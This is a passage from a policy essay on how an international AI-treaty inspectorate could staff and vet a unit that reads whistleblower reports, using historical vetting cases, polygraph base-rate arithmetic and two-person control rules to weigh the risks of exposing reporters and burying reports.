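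**Using only readers from states without frontier developers** appeals to many people as neutral, because such states have no national champion to protect. The same officers can also read every report, so nobody can infer anything about a report from who is assigned to it. But a state without a developer can still have a great deal to hide. The small ally hosts the chips, and under this rule its own citizen may read the electrician's report, which makes the rule riskier for the electrician than no rule at all. The rule would also exclude many of the people who know how large training runs work, because they tend to come from countries where those runs take place. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with missile experts.

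**Pairing officers from rival states** is a good way to stop a report from disappearing. If the American officer marked the engineer's report as a duplicate, the Chinese officer would have good reason to protest. But either officer alone could expose the engineer, and under this rule one of them always comes from the accused superpower. That is why pairing does much worse than any other option in the table. Russia's plan for five deputies would have had a similar weakness, because it gave every permanent member someone near the top of UNSCOM, including any that had something to hide.

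**A small permanent group approved by all parties** has the best figures and perhaps the best claim to legitimacy. A state that has approved the readers can't easily complain later that its enemies filtered the evidence. But the figures depend on two doubtful assumptions, that the three approved officers are those without ties to either side and that approval doesn't change how loyal they are. Every state would also know exactly which three people to recruit, and recruiting one would let it see a third of all reports for as long as that person stayed.

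Excluding the reported state's citizens is the best starting point of the five options, because it keeps most of the staff available and doesn't require governments to choose anyone. But it would need some changes to protect all three reporters.

### Allies, passports and languages

The biggest gap is that governments share intelligence. UNSCOM's recordings went to three governments, and four governments ran the office in Bahrain, so a Canadian or British reader might not protect someone who accuses the United States. If the unit also excludes citizens of the reported state's intelligence partners, the risk in the example falls to 2 percent for all three reports. Six officers can then read the report about the United States, nine can read the report about China, and six can read the report about the small ally.

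However, three of the six officers who may read reports about the United States are Chinese. The table counts only leaks to the reported state, but a Chinese officer could tell Beijing who the engineer is. Chinese intelligence might then try to recruit her, and if the FBI noticed, she would look like a spy. The unit could avoid this by excluding nationals of the accused state's main rivals too, which would leave three readers for her report. It would then have to hire more people from states without ties to either side, and one side or the other will put pressure on some of those states. Somebody also has to decide which states count as partners. A list in the treaty would be easy to apply, but it could miss some partners because governments don't publish all their intelligence agreements.

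A nationality rule must also specify whether past citizenships count. Suppose an officer was born in Shanghai, emigrated at 20 and is now only a Canadian citizen. If the rule considers only current citizenship, she could read the technician's report even if her parents still live in Shanghai. Counting every citizenship she has ever held would exclude her, although she may have left because she disliked the government and may be the best reader of technical Chinese on staff. The inspectorate should probably count past citizenships by default and allow exceptions based on a person's actual ties. Neither the rule nor the exceptions would stop someone with a false nationality, like Cherkasov.

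Who is available will often depend on language. If only the three Chinese officers read Chinese, excluding them means another case officer needs a translator. That officer and the translator together carry a risk of about 4 percent, still well below the 10 percent for one Chinese officer, provided the translator isn't a Chinese citizen too. The electrician has a worse problem if he writes in a language few foreigners learn, because almost anyone who can translate it will be a citizen of his country or an emigrant with family there. The inspectorate should look for suitable translators before such a report arrives, because it will have no time afterwards.

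Technical expertise is easier to arrange. Assessors don't see the raw report, so American experts could assess claims about China, and Chinese experts could assess claims about the United States. They shouldn't assess claims about their own country, since an American chip specialist might recognise the engineer's site from the number of chips alone.

Excluding officers by nationality also reveals information about the reports. If the unit never gives Americans a report that accuses the United States, an American officer who notices that no American was given a new report can guess which state it accuses. If he sees that the unit received 100 reports this year and that Americans were allowed to read only 60, he also knows that 40 accused his country.

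The unit can weaken this signal by sometimes excluding people at random. Suppose 40 of 100 reports are about the United States, and the unit bars Americans from those 40 and from a random 30 of the other 60. An exclusion then indicates an accusation in 40 cases out of 70, or 57 percent of the time instead of always. However, American officers can then read only 30 of the 100 reports. The rule that officers see only their own cases also helps, because they can't easily tell which reports went to others. Staff will still talk, though, and in a unit of 12 people they can notice who is busy.

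### Letting states approve the readers

The permanent group depends on states approving its members. The If Anyone Builds It draft already gives states this power over inspectors, and the agency would work with member states to keep lists of approved people. This concession is sensible for inspectors because they walk through buildings that hold commercial and military secrets, and Iraq's experience shows that a state can have good reason to fear spies among them. A list agreed in advance also makes a state less likely to ban a whole nationality during a crisis.

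The argument doesn't apply to the triage unit, whose officers never enter the state's buildings. They hold the engineer's secret, and she needs protection from the government that is asking to approve them. A state has a fair interest in not being falsely accused by a hostile reader, but the inspectorate can address that by having someone else check the clean copy.

A state that must approve the readers learns who they are, and it can also shape the group by rejecting people. Suppose 20 candidates are competing for three posts, and the state secretly has a hold over two of them. If the inspectorate draws three names at random, the chance that at least one of the two gets a post is 1 − 816/1,140, or about 28 percent. (There are 1,140 ways to choose three people from 20, and 816 of them avoid both.) If the state can first reject ten candidates, it will reject ten it has no hold over, and the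 chance rises to 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent. This takes no special skill, and the state can give a respectable reason for each rejection. A rival state with its own veto could undo the damage only if it knew which two candidates to reject.

Control by a council of two states would be worse. Scher and colleagues have good reasons for starting their Executive Council with only the United States and China, because their participation matters most and a small council can change the agreement quickly. But if the Council also appointed the triage staff, each state would help choose who reads reports about itself. Their rivalry would offer some protection, because China would want competent readers for reports about the United States. It would offer less if both governments were breaking the agreement or preferred a triage unit that found very little.

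This rivalry would not protect the electrician if the United States cared more about keeping his country's secrets than China cared about exposing them. His government has no seat on the Council, but it could ask the United States to reject a particular candidate, and China might agree in return for the rejection of a candidate it opposed. Governments routinely trade votes this way, and they could make the deal without mentioning the undeclared chips.

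Member states will still want some say over a unit that can trigger inspections of their territory. They could agree in the treaty on readers' qualifications and on the rules that exclude readers from particular cases, and leave the choice of individuals to an appointments board whose members hold no government post. If the founding states also insist on approving individuals, they should have a fixed period to do so, and the board's candidate should take the post if they fail to agree in that time. In a council of two, a majority means both members, so without a deadline either one could leave the unit with no readers.

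## Recruiting and vetting triage staff

An appointments board can be independent of governments and still struggle to find out whether a candidate is independent too. It can check a degree and telephone a former professor, but it has no right to see police files, bank records or records of border crossings. States have those records, but the state that knows most about a candidate is often the one the unit most needs to keep out. If an American applies to be a case officer, for example, US agencies can investigate him far better than the inspectorate can, but the engineer's report is an accusation against the United States.

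### Who could check a candidate

NATO and the European Union leave much of the vetting to the candidate's own country. An Estonian who wanted a NATO or EU post with access to classified information first had to pass a security check in Estonia, according to the *Annual Review 2008* of the Security Police of the Republic of Estonia. The Commission official who complained to Panyi about screening in 2025 described much the same procedure.

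This suits NATO fairly well, because an Estonian security service has strong reasons to keep Russian agents out of the alliance. Even so, the United States, Britain, France and Germany carefully filter the intelligence they give NATO instead of relying on clearances alone (Lobjakas, 2009, *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*).

The member states of an AI inspectorate would be checking on one another, so a national security clearance would be worth much less there. A clearance certifies that someone is loyal to their own state, but the triage unit needs staff who would keep secrets from that state. An American investigator might well consider an officer unreliable because he would refuse to tell Washington about a whistleblower.

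| Who vets | What they can find out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Home state | Convictions, taxes, family and political past | It can recommend its own agent or smear a critic |
| Host state | Contacts, travel and money since the candidate arrived | It knows little about earlier years, and may be an ally of the reported state |
| The inspectorate | Degrees, references, interviews and papers the candidate agrees to hand over | It can't compel anyone to answer, and a trained agent may have genuine papers |
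| Several states together | Whatever each service already knows, including about other states' agents | More governments learn the candidate's name, and any of them can invent an objection |

A candidate's home state may not be the right one to ask about their background. Brazil could have said little about the true past of Cherkasov, who posed as a Brazilian until the Dutch intelligence service exposed him. Asking several states would work better, since rivals have a motive to expose each other's agents. But intelligence services rarely explain how they know something. If China warns, without offering evidence, that an American candidate works for the CIA, the warning may be true, or China may be trying to keep the best chip specialist in the pool from being hired.

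The inspectorate should therefore decide for itself whether a candidate is suitable, and use states only as sources of evidence. It could ask the home state, the host and two or three others for facts that the candidate can respond to, such as a conviction or an undeclared job at a ministry, and give little weight to opinions offered without supporting facts. If a state didn't reply within, say, 60 days, the inspectorate would go ahead without it. The UN had a somewhat similar arrangement from 1953, in which the United States only gave advice, though in practice that advice could work as a veto.

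### The American loyalty programme

The pressure on American staff at the UN began before the programme did. In 1952, a grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned some of them, and several refused to answer, citing the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff complaints, later recorded that on 20 June Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed an editor who had also refused to answer the UN's own questions about his job application. In October, Lie put another man on special leave after he refused to discuss membership of the Communist Party, according to the tribunal's *Judgement No. 30*.

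A commission of jurists then advised Lie not to employ Americans whom he had reasonable grounds to suspect of espionage or subversion against the United States. It also said that Washington should give him the information he needed to judge this. President Truman agreed on 9 January 1953. The version of his order in the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), which includes later amendments, sets out the procedure:

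1. The Secretary-General sends the State Department the name of each American employee or candidate.
2. Officials search the files of the FBI and other agencies.
3. If they find "derogatory" information, the FBI carries out a full investigation.
4. A Loyalty Board, which a second order added in June 1953, considers whether there is "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government.
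5. The Secretary-General receives the board's opinion and decides what to do.

Meanwhile, 21 of the staff Lie had dismissed appealed to the tribunal, which found that he had dismissed 11 of them illegally, according to TIME's *Defeat for the U.S*. The tribunal awarded them a total of $179,420. The United States and Greece argued that the General Assembly could block the awards, according to The Press' *Dismissals by U.N* (1954), and the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion.

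In *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice advised by nine votes to three that the UN General Assembly had no right on any grounds to refuse to pay compensation the tribunal had awarded. The court reasoned that the tribunal was a real court whose judgments were final. Those judgments bound the Assembly because Secretary-General Trygve Lie had signed the employment contracts on behalf of the whole UN. The Assembly's control over the budget did not entitle it to leave the UN's debts unpaid.

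An inspectorate needs a tribunal like this, but financial awards alone won't protect its triage staff. The average award was about $16,300, which a state would consider a low price for getting an honest case officer out of the unit, particularly as the inspectorate would be paying.

A government can also get staff removed without a dismissal. Peter Duberg, who worked for UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, refused to fill in two American questionnaires or appear before the Loyalty Board, according to a later opinion of the International Court of Justice. UNESCO did not renew his contract. In *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1955), the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization had to weigh national inquiries against the independence of international staff. It found for the UNESCO staff, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

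The programme continued for three decades after these defeats. William Hinton, an American author of several books on China, advised a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). He passed the American loyalty check in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 the clearance didn't come, and the FAO told him it could not complete his appointment without a report from Washington, so he went back to the project as an employee of the Chinese government.

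The clearance arrived after about 20 months, by which time Hinton had sued. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), Judge Troutman found the whole order unconstitutional. It never defined "derogatory information", and it covered every post whatever the duties. Officials could pass an unchecked accusation to an employer before the accused person could answer it, which in his view could make the later hearing "a sham". He also issued an injunction against the government, according to Roy's *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit had already reached a similar conclusion about applicants to the World Health Organization in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984).

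Both rulings rest on the US Constitution, so they would not help a Chinese candidate whom Beijing had smeared. The inspectorate has to write the protections into its own staff rules. Candidates should know the grounds for refusal in advance, and should see any allegation and answer it before the appointments board sees it. The grounds matter as much as the procedure. The American order listed, as one reason for doubt, unauthorised disclosure of confidential government information in circumstances that might suggest disloyalty. A former government whistleblower could fail that test, yet might understand the engineer better than anyone else on the staff.

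### When the vetting officer is the spy

Herman Simm ran the security department of Estonia's defence ministry from June 2004 to November 2006. As the country's National Security Authority, he also issued the certificates that allowed Estonian officials to read classified NATO and EU documents. He had been working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, since 1995.

Simm collected at least 386 classified documents for the SVR, most of them from foreign states or international organisations. He also collected personal data that could help it recruit other Estonians, according to the Security Police of the Republic of Estonia. In 2009 a court sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians*, in Maclean's, reports that investigators were then looking into the people he had issued clearances to. The investigation doesn't mean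 he had cleared another spy, but an inspectorate in the same position would have to recheck everyone its vetting officer had approved.

The checks on Simm himself had found nothing. He had been a KGB informant from 1985 to 1991, but no list of the KGB's agents remained in Estonia after the Soviet collapse, and the law at the time gave the Security Police only ten days for a check. The agency says it checked him before the SVR recruited him, but it was defending its own work, and its dates leave little time for a check before the recruitment. Simm joined the ministry on 3 August 1995, the agency dates his spying from that summer, and he received access to top secret files at the end of November.

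Refusing Simm a clearance would have been difficult anyway. Officials had to give reasons that could survive a challenge in court, and he would automatically have lost his job. Officials will hesitate to act on a suspicion they can't prove when someone's job depends on the clearance. This is another reason to let the triage unit withdraw access without ending anyone's employment. An officer under reasonable doubt would move elsewhere in the inspectorate at the same rank and salary.

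The inspectorate also has to limit what its vetting staff can do. Someone outside their office should vet them, and they shouldn't know which successful candidates will read reports. Once they have decided on a candidate, another office should keep the file, because it would be as useful to someone trying to recruit an insider as the UN's personnel files were.

### What a test can find in a unit of 20

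Organisations with secrets often look for a test that would show conclusively whom they can trust. The best known is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a National Research Council committee of American scientists, explains why such a test works poorly when spies are rare.

The committee imagines 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10, it also fails 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16 percent of them. Only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy. If examiners require a stronger reaction before failing someone, they fail only 39 loyal employees, but they also catch only 2 of the spies.

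The table applies the same error rates to a triage unit of 20 people. The figures for the unit are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

| | 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Unit of 20, one spy | Unit of 20, no spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting: spies caught | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sensitive setting: loyal staff flagged | 1,598 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Strict setting: spies caught | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
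| Strict setting: loyal staff flagged | 39 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

At the sensitive setting, about three loyal people fail whether or not the unit contains a spy, so three failures tell the inspectorate almost nothing. If each officer has the 2 percent chance of being compromised assumed earlier, someone who fails is a spy about 9 percent of the time:

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.16) ≈ 0.09.

Of every 11 people who fail, ten are loyal and one is a spy. That is much better than one spy in every 200 people who fail, because the assumed share of spies is 20 times higher.

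A small unit can't absorb these errors. Exclusion by nationality may leave only three officers who can read a report about the United States, and the chance that at least one of three loyal officers fails is 1 − 0.84³, or 41 percent. With yearly testing, 58 percent of loyal officers will fail at least once in five years if the errors are independent from one year to the next.

Real polygraphs probably do worse than this, because the National Research Council assumed better accuracy than the evidence supports, and most of that evidence comes from mock crimes in laboratories. Spies may learn to control their reactions. Truthful people from stigmatised groups may react as liars do, so a loyal Chinese officer whose colleagues already distrust her might fail. The Council accepts that polygraphs can deter people or prompt confessions, because people believe they work. But it advises agencies to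 treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and notes that no more accurate follow-up test exists.

The arithmetic also applies to ordinary warning signs. Many honest people have debts or a brother abroad, so in a unit of 20, most of the people who show these signs will be honest.

### Checks after hiring

Simm passed his checks and spied for 13 years, so the inspectorate has to keep vetting staff after hiring them. He had about half a dozen properties, a collection of expensive paintings and frequent holidays, but according to Lobjakas, the authorities did not ask how he paid for them until late. The SVR paid him at least $100,000, possibly much more. The known sum averages about $8,000 a year, and since it came in cash, a check of his bank account could easily have missed it. He would have found it harder to explain his assets in a yearly declaration of everything he owned.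 The inspectorate should require such a declaration from staff. It should cover their spouses too, because Estonian authorities believed that Simm's wife was complicit but didn't have enough evidence to prosecute her.

Simm's second handler, Sergei Yakovlev, was an SVR officer who lived as a Portuguese businessman, so a duty to report approaches by foreign officials would not have covered him. Some people in Estonia reported his attempts to make contact, and the Security Police of the Republic of Estonia thanks them in its review. The triage unit's rule should therefore cover anyone who shows an unusual interest in an officer's work, whatever they claim to be. Simm met his handlers in at least 15 countries, combining the meetings with business trips and holidays. Investigators could have compared a record of his private travel with the movements of a known SVR officer, though the record would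 not have exposed him by itself, since he could have explained the trips as holidays.

Family ties change as well. An officer may marry, or his sister may take a job at a state-owned company in the reported state. A yearly interview could cover these changes, and the supervisor could then move the officer to other cases before anyone makes a threat. Officers will only be frank in these interviews if honest answers don't damage their careers.

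Money was only part of Simm's motive. He had lost his post as head of the Estonian police and been offered a much lower one. The SVR promised him a general's rank and a decoration, and he believed the promise for a long time. Simm claimed that the SVR had blackmailed him, but the Security Police doubts this because he worked for the SVR for so long.

Bank statements don't show that kind of grievance, and clumsy vetting can create it. A unit that treats three loyal officers as suspects after a failed test gives each a reason to resent the unit. Supervisors should tell a cleared officer plainly that the matter is closed and give back any interesting work they took away.

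### Ties to AI companies

The staff who best understand the engineer's report will often have worked for companies like hers, and may want to do so again. Her company has as much reason as her government to find out who wrote the report, and it can offer triage staff things that no one would call a bribe, such as a job.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) says that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It gives no source for these figures, but if they are roughly right, the gap is at least about $370,000 a year. That is more than the $300,000 that Abouammo received for passing on Twitter users' data, and a company can pay it openly as a salary. Even without being asked, an officer who hopes for a job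 there may decide that a report about the company isn't credible.

The inspectorate can narrow the pay gap by raising salaries for its assessors, the only staff who need to be experts in training large models. Case officers need judgement, languages and enough technical knowledge to recognise a violation. Paying four assessors $500,000 each instead of $130,000 would cost an extra $1.48 million a year, about 2.5 percent of the assumed price of the engineer's 2,000 chips. This would cause difficulty within the inspectorate, because assessors might then earn several times as much as their supervisor.

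Shares create a more direct conflict. If an assessor holds $400,000 of shares in the engineer's company and news of an inspection would cut the share price by 15 percent, confirming her claim would cost him $60,000. Shares in a competitor would give him the opposite incentive. He could also sell before the inspection, and anyone who noticed the sale might guess that one was coming. Staff should sell their holdings in AI developers and chip suppliers before they start. If a recruit can't sell because the company is private, the inspectorate should exclude him from reports about that company and its direct competitors. The case system can enforce this the same way it separates rival states.

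Friendships with former colleagues are harder to deal with than financial interests, which staff can sell. A case officer who used to work at a whistleblower's company might recognise her from her phrasing, or recognise the manager she accuses and want to protect him. Case officers should not read or assess reports about their former employers.

Officers should also have to disclose job talks with a company as soon as they begin, and lose access to reports about that company the same day. A ban on working for AI developers for two years after leaving would reduce the temptation, although officers would still remember the engineer's report when the ban ended. It would also discourage good candidates unless the inspectorate paid officers during the ban. With 12 case officers on five-year contracts, an average of 2.4 would leave each year, so paying each of them $130,000 a year for two years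 would cost $624,000 annually.

### Short contracts or long ones

Short contracts limit how long any one insider can read reports, and they bring in people with recent technical knowledge. But they also increase the number of former staff who have read reports. Filling 12 posts for 20 years takes 80 people on three-year contracts and 24 on ten-year contracts. If officers start looking for work in their final year, about four of the 12 will be looking at any time on three-year contracts, compared with one or two on ten-year contracts.

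The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this already drives away expertise. They also note that AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an expert hired ten years ago might be of little use. Case officers and assessors therefore need different contracts. Case officers know the reporters' secrets and need less knowledge of the latest techniques, so they could serve a single term of about ten years. Assessors, who don't read raw reports, could serve for three to five years.

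The long term should not be renewable. Duberg's case shows how an organisation can use an expiring contract against someone who has displeased a government, and an officer who can't be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. But a spy who gets in could stay for ten years, which makes the yearly checks more important.

### How much the inspectorate may ask

Through these checks, the inspectorate would learn a lot about an officer's money, marriage, travel, friends and job prospects. Some honest people will not apply because of this, and some spouses will have to declare their savings even though they did not choose to work there. The inspectorate should ask only for information that could change what an officer is allowed to read. If a declaration leads to no action, the inspectorate could keep the conclusion and delete most of the supporting papers after a few years, although investigators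 would then have less evidence if a leak were discovered later.

Protecting staff members' privacy conflicts with hiding which of them read reports. Troutman objected to the American programme partly because it covered people whose jobs involved nothing sensitive. But in the earlier example of a state with 60 nationals on the staff, screening only the six who read reports would reveal who they are. Screening all 60 would produce more errors, because at the polygraph's 16 percent rate, a test of 60 loyal people wrongly flags about ten, compared with about one in a group of six. As a compromise, the inspectorate could ask the state for the same few facts about all 60, such as convictions and government jobs, and have its own staff carry out the intrusive checks on the six.

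Even neutral vetting questions affect some nationalities more than others. A Swiss candidate with parents in Geneva has little to declare, while a Chinese candidate with parents in Shanghai has a tie that Beijing could exploit. If the appointments board rejects everyone with close relatives in a state that might threaten them, it will hire almost no Chinese officers, even though no rule mentions nationality. The board should hire the Chinese candidate if she is the best applicant, and keep her away from the reports that could put her parents at risk.

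## Two-person handling and what it costs

Vetting lowers the chance that a case officer works for a state but can't eliminate it. An insider who works alone could bury or alter the engineer's report unnoticed. Organisations that guard nuclear weapons and codes deal with this risk by forbidding people to work alone.

### Two people at the weapon, the lock and the server

The US Air Force has "no-lone zones" around its nuclear weapons, where at least two authorised people must be present. Under *DAFI91-101* (2020), its instruction on nuclear weapons safety, each member of a pair must know the task well enough to spot a wrong act promptly, and must step in to stop it. It is a violation for anyone to be alone with an opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a pair. In an earlier version of these rules, *Nuclear Surety Tamper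 Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the aim was to prevent a lone person from doing anything wrong, whereas the aim in the 2020 instruction is only to "minimize and detect" opportunities to do so.

A US Department of Defense manual requires two people at almost every operation on a nuclear weapon, but it also requires that the total number of people be kept to the minimum the work allows. The triage unit has the same two conflicting aims.

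Some equipment makes it physically hard to break the two-person rule. In American missile silos, two people must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. During some maintenance work at launch centres, two combination locks secure the entrance, and the US Air Force allows nobody to know both combinations.

The triage unit could split an encryption key in much the same way. Suppose the key to the engineer's report is 4829. The system gives one person a random number, 1763, and another person 3166. Adding the two numbers digit by digit and dropping any tens gives 4829 again (6 + 6 = 12 becomes 2). Neither person can learn anything about the key from their own number alone. Real keys are far longer. Related methods produce three shares, any two of which recover the key, so the file stays readable if one person is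 ill.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, adopted a two-person rule in 2013 after Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered its computers, leaked its documents. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that an administrator would need another administrator present to open or move key information, and that only teams of two could enter server rooms. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier 2013) reports that he expected this to take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix. Schneier adds that a similar change had followed when John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold encryption secrets.

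The NSA was slow to apply its own two-person rule. In a 2016 audit of four sites, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had only partly put two-person control of its data centres in place. At three of the sites, auditors saw unlocked server racks, so anyone already inside could reach the machines. The NSA had counted its users with special privileges but had not reduced their number. Much of the published audit is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell how often administrators still worked alone.

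Two-person handling offers less protection in the triage unit than it does around nuclear weapons. Someone harms with a weapon mainly by tampering with it, which a partner can see. Snowden also had to copy the roughly 1.5 million documents that the inspector general says he took, because nobody could memorise them. But the cooling fault in hall 4 fits into one sentence, and a colleague who watches the case officer read it can't tell whether he will repeat it.

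### What a second reader prevents and adds

The Air Force rule, copied literally, would require two case officers to be present whenever anyone opened, copied, edited, released, closed or deleted the engineer's text. An insider could then bury or falsify her report only if his partner colluded or failed to pay attention. If each officer has the 2 percent chance of being compromised assumed earlier, and their loyalties are independent, the probability that both are compromised is 0.02² = 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

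Either officer acting alone can still expose the whistleblower. If each officer independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, almost twice the risk with a single reader.

These two effects are equal in size. If each officer has a probability p of being compromised, and the probability that both are compromised is J, then with one reader the risks of exposure and burial are both p. Adding a second reader lowers the risk of burial by p − J, to J, and raises the risk of exposure by the same amount, to 2p − J. If betrayal were the only danger, a second reader would therefore be worth having only if burying the report did more harm than exposing the engineer, whatever the value of p.

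The engineer would probably say that exposure is worse, since she could go to prison for it. But officers also make honest mistakes, and a second reader helps with those too. Suppose one officer wrongly closes 5 percent of sound reports through misjudgement, and two officers working separately both do so in 0.25 percent of cases. Counting both deliberate and mistaken closures, a second reader lowers the risk that a report is wrongly closed by about 6.7 percentage points and raises the risk of exposure by about 2. A second reader is then worthwhile even if exposure is three times as harmful as wrongful closure. If the second officer is inattentive and catches only half of the wrong closures, a second reader is worthwhile only if exposure is less than about 1.7 times as harmful.

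### Pairs that fail together

The figure of one in 2,500 depends on the officers' loyalties being unrelated. If they have a correlation of r, the chance that both are compromised is

J = p² + r·p(1 − p).

The table shows how this changes the risks when p is 0.02.

| Correlation r | Both compromised | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 3.76% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 2.98% |
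| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes collusion about six times as likely as it would be with no correlation. If one officer works for a state, the probability that his partner does too rises from 2 percent to 11.8 percent. At a correlation of 1, the second officer adds no protection, because the two are always loyal or disloyal together.

Two officers who share a nationality are more likely to be compromised together, since one government can put pressure on both. The same risk arises if a hostile personnel officer hired both, or if both hope to return to the same company. A manager who writes both officers' appraisals can also tell them to close a file, and they might obey even if neither is a spy. The two officers should therefore report to different managers and have been hired by different recruiters. Pairing citizens of rival states would reduce the risk further, but one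 of the two may come from the accused state.

How the unit forms its pairs matters even if officers' loyalties are independent. Among 12 case officers, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 2.3 percent. If officers choose their own partners, those two can work together whenever they need to. If the software draws a random pair for each case, any two particular officers have a 1 in 66 chance of getting a given case, which brings the risk that both officers on it are compromised back to 0.04 percent. Random pairs also make it harder for two officers to get used to approving each other's work without checking it.

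Bunn (2004) mentions in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Russian nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule, but a third person would add little here. With three independent readers, the chance that all are compromised falls to one in 125,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 5.9 percent.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that this could make the sites less secure. He treated extra guards as a form of redundancy, meaning spare parts or people intended to take over when others fail. Engineers can often assume that a spare pump doesn't affect the first one, but guards affect each other.

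Sagan describes three ways in which redundancy can backfire. One failure can defeat all the guards at once, as when a new guard turns out to work for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because each expects the others to be vigilant. Finally, managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for the first two mechanisms but not the third.

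The triage unit could suffer from all of them. The second reader who leaks is an example of the first. Shirking could occur if the case officer skims a report because a colleague will check it, while the colleague assumes that the officer has read it properly. Leaders who trust the pairs may allow more detail into the files than they otherwise would.

Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards influence each other but replied that nobody had measured how strongly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the same were true of officers checking a file for a mistake, one officer would notice it 75 percent of the time. The chance that at least one officer notices would be 84 percent with two officers at 60 percent each, 83 percent with three at 45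 percent each, and zero with six, who would each be at zero percent. Bunn showed that the result changes if each additional person instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Two officers would then notice 87 percent of mistakes and three would notice 90 percent, and the chance of noticing a mistake would never fall to zero, however many officers were added.

Adding a second officer is worthwhile in both versions, which differ only on whether to add a third. A pair does worse than one person only if working together lowers each officer's vigilance from 75 percent to below 50 percent.

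Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can have advantages, because a two-person rule needs enough people to form pairs. But he warned that rushed hiring leads to weaker background checks, which makes an insider more likely. If the inspectorate suddenly doubled the triage unit so that every report had a second reader, p itself might go up.

### What happens when nurses check each other

Hospitals provide better data on shirking than nuclear sites do, because nurses often have to check each other's work before giving a drug. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses they saw given. Nurses completed some form of check for more than 93 percent of these, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent.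 In nearly all the others, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. The required checks made no significant difference to the number of errors.

The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to judge whether they work. When nurses chose to check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. They may have checked more carefully when they saw a reason to, but the doses they picked may have differed in other ways. The comparison concerns only honest mistakes, so it applies to an inattentive second officer but not to a disloyal one.

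The triage unit could use its software to keep the two officers' decisions independent. The second officer would read the raw report and record a decision before seeing the first officer's, and the two would discuss the case only if they disagreed. This takes much longer than glancing at a colleague's conclusion, and people under pressure will look for shortcuts. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes checks in one hospital that were "performative at best" because nurses had too little time and too few colleagues.

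Training and reminders won't make two-person handling work if no second person is free. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, including one in a Malaysian unit for newborn babies. After lectures, posters and a new standard procedure there, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79 percent to 5 percent, mainly because no second nurse was free. Junior nurses also hesitated to ask senior ones for a check, fearing it would look like criticism. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting double-checks to riskier steps and paying for the staff those checks require.

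### Which steps need a second person

A second person can supervise many actions without reading the report. To open the engineer's report, the case officer would need one share of the key from a key holder who works outside the unit. The key holder would see the case number, the officer's name and the reason for the request, and could refuse if the case was assigned to another officer. This avoids adding another reader, but the key holder can't judge what the officer writes about the report.

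| Step | Who acts | Second person | What the second person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the raw report | Case officer | Key holder | Case number, officer and reason |
| Copy or print it | Case officer | Key holder | Number of pages and recipient |
| Edit the list of claims | Case officer | The reporter, or another case officer if she doesn't reply | The list, and for the case officer also the raw report |
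| Release the clean copy | Case officer | Release officer | The draft and the assessor's judgement |
| Close the case | Case officer | Another case officer | The raw report, but not the first decision |
| Delete the report | Supervisor | Someone from outside the unit | Case number and the date when deletion is due |

Nobody may edit the raw report, so the case officer can falsify the case only in what he writes about it. The engineer is the best person to check that, because she already knows what she wrote. The system, not the case officer, would send her the list of claims through the anonymous channel. If the list wrongly said 200 chips, she could correct it, and the supervisor would hear about the correction. But she may never log in again, and opening the list would be dangerous if her employer is watching her screen. It should therefore contain only the main figures, and she should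 be able to decline it when she sends the report.

Closing a report is the step that most clearly justifies a second reader, because all further work on the report stops and no assessor or release officer will come across a mistake later. Deletion is even more final, but it is rarely urgent, and a 30-day delay would give other staff time to object.

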